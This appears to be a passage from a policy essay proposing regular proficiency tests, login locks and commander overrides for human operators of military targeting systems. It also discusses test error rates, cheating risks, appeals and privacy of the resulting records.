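A test matters little if an operator who fails it goes straight back to the console. The Air Force already makes drone crews work under supervision when their currency lapses, and Israeli Patriot operators who failed an examination came off alert duty automatically. A weapon or targeting system could enforce a similar rule at login. An operator whose last pass was too old, or was on an earlier version of the software, could still watch tracks and practise on recorded ones, but could not approve an attack alone.

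Commanders would find such a lock harder to ignore than the expired certifications of the Navy's crews in Japan in 2017.

Mistakes in testing then have serious consequences. With the ten-case test, 14 or 15 of 120 fully competent operators would lose their access by chance. With 40 cases, about five would. Allowing one retake would help them, but it would also let more operators pass who should fail. An operator who handles only 60 per cent of cases correctly has a 62 per cent chance of passing at least one of two ten-case tests. It is better to use a longer test and let operators who fail work under supervision, rather than exclude them completely, until they retake it.

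### Objections

Commanders will object most strongly to losing operators during a war. A battery with six operators, four of them lapsed, cannot send four people away while missiles are arriving, and a lapsed operator is probably better than none. So the lock would need an override that a commander could use at once, with a record of who used it and why. The commander could pair each lapsed operator with a current one, or drill the lapsed operators on the spot. In the brain-game data of Kumar and colleagues, players lost about half of their gains after a break of 400 days, but one more game, lasting a minute or less, brought most of them back to their old level. Those games measured quick attention, so there is no reason to expect legal reasoning to recover in a minute, though the skill of finding the right screen might.

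Regular testing is less of a burden than it appears. Four 15-minute tests a year would take one hour of each operator's time, and people who keep their skills could skip refreshers that they now have to attend. Short sessions can also be effective. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* summarises a trial with 89 hospital staff, who were 2.9 times as likely to retain their resuscitation skills after three sessions of about five minutes each. The main burden is the lawyers' time. If each legal case took six hours of their time in all, a bank of 200 would take 1,200 hours, most of one lawyer's working year. That is too much for a single unit, but a whole service could share the bank.

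Scheduling by scores would also tempt people to cheat. A high score lets an operator go six months without training, so she has a reason to ask colleagues for the answers, and a unit with too few instructors has a reason to pick easy cases. Using examiners from outside the unit and drawing cases at random would prevent much of this. A subtler way to cheat is to override the system on every doubtful track, believing that examiners penalize only wrongful firing. To make that strategy fail, the test would have to include enough real missiles and count each missed one as an error.

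Some operators will dispute their results, particularly on legal cases, where an experienced officer may disagree with the panel and be right. Operators should be able to see the panel's reasons and appeal to a lawyer who did not sit on it. If many good operators give the same answer and the panel marked it wrong, the case is probably flawed, and the service should remove it and correct the scores.

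Privacy is harder to settle. The record would contain each operator's mistakes about whom it is lawful to kill and an estimate of how quickly he or she forgets. A promotion board might want to see it, and so might a prosecutor after a disastrous strike. The service could keep the scores from promotion boards and show commanders only whether an operator is fit for duty, but it could not promise that a court would never demand the rest. A commander who lets an operator fire after she has failed a test will also find that decision much harder to defend than if she had never been tested, so some commanders may prefer not to know. The service should therefore make the tests compulsory rather than leave the choice to each commander.
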